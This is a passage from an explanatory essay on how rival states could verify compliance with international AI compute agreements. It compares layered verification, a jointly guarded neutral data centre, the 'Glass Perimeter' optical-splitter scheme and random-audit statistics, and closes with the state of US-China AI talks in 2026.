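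The chance of missing a violation depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. In an invented example, each of six layers misses a violation 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all six miss it in 0.07% of cases. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people and intelligence, but the two groups fail independently of each other, all six miss it in 9% of cases.

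Adding layers also helps little if they all leave the same gap. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts: checking that chips were used as declared, checking that those uses obeyed the rules, finding undeclared work in known data centres, and finding hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever part is least protected. If verifiers would detect 95% of violations in the first three parts but only 40% of hidden data centres, the whole system would catch a cheat about 40% of the time.

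Baker and colleagues describe verification as a task between a "Prover" and a "Verifier", which could be a state or a third party. They deliberately leave aside which organisations should do the verifying, so their layers supply evidence but no procedure for several verifiers to reach one verdict. If the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest increasingly severe steps, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. B can request clarification alone, but shutting down A's data centre requires A's cooperation or pressure from others.

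The inspected state may consider a third-party verifier more impartial, but such a verifier would lack a major power's intelligence service. Baker and colleagues suggest that a smaller state could trust the United States to check China, and China to check the United States. However, a state that only repeats the American verdict does not count as an additional participant under the bounds.

The technical layers are also far from ready. These schemes need security technologies of a kind in which Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024, across its own products and those of its competitor AMD. If chips prove insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because states could attach them to existing chips and buy them from suppliers they trust.

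### Two mechanisms and one data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, relies less on people. It treats staff interviews and similar methods as useful additions but too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves. Its main proposal uses commitments, which are short strings that fix a piece of data without revealing it. A's data centre would produce commitments for its code, models and data. A would later reveal the originals to a neutral data centre, which would check them against the commitments and test whether the work was allowed. A and B would build and guard the neutral data centre together, and neither could read the data inside.

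The commitments could come from security features already present in some AI chips or from new equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest running both methods in parallel, so that a flaw in the AI chips would not affect the network equipment. But both methods send their results to the neutral data centre, so a single fault there could still falsify every verdict.

A single neutral data centre, like any single neutral verifier, is enough only if it never fails. To tolerate one corrupt centre, the rivals would need three centres if messages always arrive on time, or four if they may be late. Each centre would need its own builders and guards. If A and B jointly controlled all the centres, one successful attack on their shared procedures could corrupt all of them.

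Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They prefer new equipment outside the AI chips because older factories could make it under joint supervision. Inspectors cannot check the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

### The same light for both sides

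The Glass Perimeter, a 2026 scheme based on a draft by Naci Cankaya, assumes that rivals will never trust the same chip, so each uses its own. Suppose B is checking A's data centre, where AI models answer users' requests.

1. Every answer leaves the building as pulses of light. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, sends a copy to a computer that B owns inside the building.
2. B's computer calculates a hash of each answer, numbers it and signs it. Only the number, hash and signature may leave, and A checks them before passing them on to B's government.
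3. B chooses which answers to audit. For each one, A brings the original request and the model into a sealed room.
4. A's and B's computers in that room both repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recorded hash. B's computer may send out only a signed verdict.

The case for the scheme is that neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because A can see everything B's equipment sends out and B decides what to examine. States would mostly have to combine existing technologies, but the design is at an early stage and many parts need further work.

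The splitter is meant to ensure that both sides receive the same data. But Lamport and colleagues warned in 1982 that two receivers on a shared wire may read a marginal signal differently, and the same problem applies to an optical splitter. Although the splitter cannot deliberately send B false data, A controls the lamp and can send a pulse of borderline brightness, which one sensor may read as 1 and the other as 0.

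The hashes make such a difference easy to notice, since changing one bit changes the whole hash. A can compare B's hash with its own before passing it on. If A doesn't report a mismatch, the answer will fail any later audit. If A blocks the message, B will notice the missing number. But a mismatch does not show whether A dimmed the pulse or B's computer reported a false hash. Error-correcting codes and repeated transmission can deal with accidental errors. For deliberate interference, the treaty would need to set a limit on mismatches and missing numbers.

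An audit can also end with A's computer reporting "compliant" and B's reporting "violation", and no protocol between the two can resolve that disagreement. The scheme allows for a neutral state's computer in the sealed room, or a visit by human experts. With a third computer, the neutral state would have the deciding vote, so A and B would both have to trust it. Its computer would also be in A's building, where A could cut the power.

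The sealed room protects A's secrets by keeping the files inside, so B can show C a signed verdict of "violation" but not the evidence for it. If A's computer has signed the opposite verdict, C has only the two rivals' conflicting verdicts.

### What 300 clean audits prove

Suppose a share p of A's answers violate the treaty and B audits n answers at random. The chance that every audited answer is clean is (1−p)^n. If 1% of the answers violate the treaty, the chance that 300 audits all come back clean is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean audits, B can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the answers violate the treaty. This 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, so 10,000 clean audits lower it to about 0.03%.

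This calculation does not depend on the size of the data centre, so a large one needs no more audits than a small one. But more cheating can remain in a large one. If A's data centre produces ten million answers a day, 1% is 100,000 forbidden answers. A single forbidden answer, such as a weapon design, has a 0.003% chance of appearing among 300 audits. Random audits therefore suit limits on large-scale activity much better than bans on rare acts.

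The formula also assumes that an audit always detects a violation. If audits detect only half of them, 300 clean audits put an upper limit of about 2% on the cheating rate, instead of 1%. An audit can also fail an honest answer, because AI calculations do not always give exactly the same result when repeated. If one honest answer in a thousand failed to match, B would see at least one failure in 300 audits on about one day in four. The treaty would have to allow some failures, which a cheat could exploit, or require exactly repeatable calculations.

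A cap on training runs is harder to audit this way. Training normally requires constant communication among all the machines in a data centre, so repeating one stage could require the whole data centre. Newer methods divide the work among groups of machines that communicate only occasionally, which might let B audit one group at a time. However, auditing a known data centre would not reveal a hidden one.

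### Judging alone and acting together

The bounds do not apply to several of these designs because they do not require a common verdict. With the six layers or the basic Glass Perimeter, B examines the evidence and decides for itself whether A complied. C and D can do the same if they have access, much as members of the test-ban treaty judge its shared data for themselves.

| Design | Who decides | What one dishonest state can do |
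|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processors from two blocs | both processors must agree | shut devices down |
| Rules that all approvers sign | all approvers | veto new rules |
| Six layers | each state for itself | hide evidence or announce a false finding |
| Neutral data centre | the data centre | withhold data, or falsify verdicts if it corrupts the centre |
| Glass Perimeter without a neutral | each state for itself | cause a dispute that nobody can settle |

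Separate judgments are enough when each state can also respond separately. If B concludes that A broke the cap, B can stop complying too. Aarne and Petrie argue that responding quickly in this way discourages cheating, because the first state to cheat gains only a small lead. In their simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe for both. The value of cheating is then 1.5 × 0.9 times the cheater's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, which exceeds the value of keeping the agreement only if that chance is above 74%.

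The model does not include mistaken verdicts. Suppose A complies, but B concludes in good faith that it did not and starts a run above the cap. A sees a real violation by B and responds in kind. The agreement collapses although neither state set out to cheat. If they had needed to reach a common verdict, they would at least have had to compare their evidence first.

Separate judgments are also not enough when states must act together. Sanctions by C and D have little force if C believes A and D believes B. A joint inspection or a shutdown of A's chips requires a single decision, so the bounds apply again. States can avoid voting on each training run if every approver signs a cap in advance and the chips enforce it. They then make the hard decision before any of them is accused, but they have to trust the chips.

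Shutting down one state's chips remains difficult under any design that protects the major powers. Aarne and Petrie discuss devices that need regular licences, which any one of several major states could sign. The devices would stop working only if all of those states refused. This prevents rivals from jointly disabling A's chips, but it also means that A, if it is one of the licensing states, can always license its own chips.

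### Pilots and talks

Work has begun on developing and testing parts of these schemes. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests. All three participants cooperated willingly, so the pilot did not test how the technology would work between hostile states. Baker and colleagues also report that research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

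Diplomacy between the United States and China has not reached verification. The two presidents ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The governments did announce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

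An incident channel needs no consensus protocol because broadcast between two states is trivial. The receiver must still decide whether to believe a warning, however. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. President Trump opposed global rules on AI while President Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. These disputes matter for verification because most of the schemes depend on knowing who makes the chips and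 where they go.

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise would be much harder to check than a cap on training runs. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious work, because states would have to let inspectors into some of their most secret systems.
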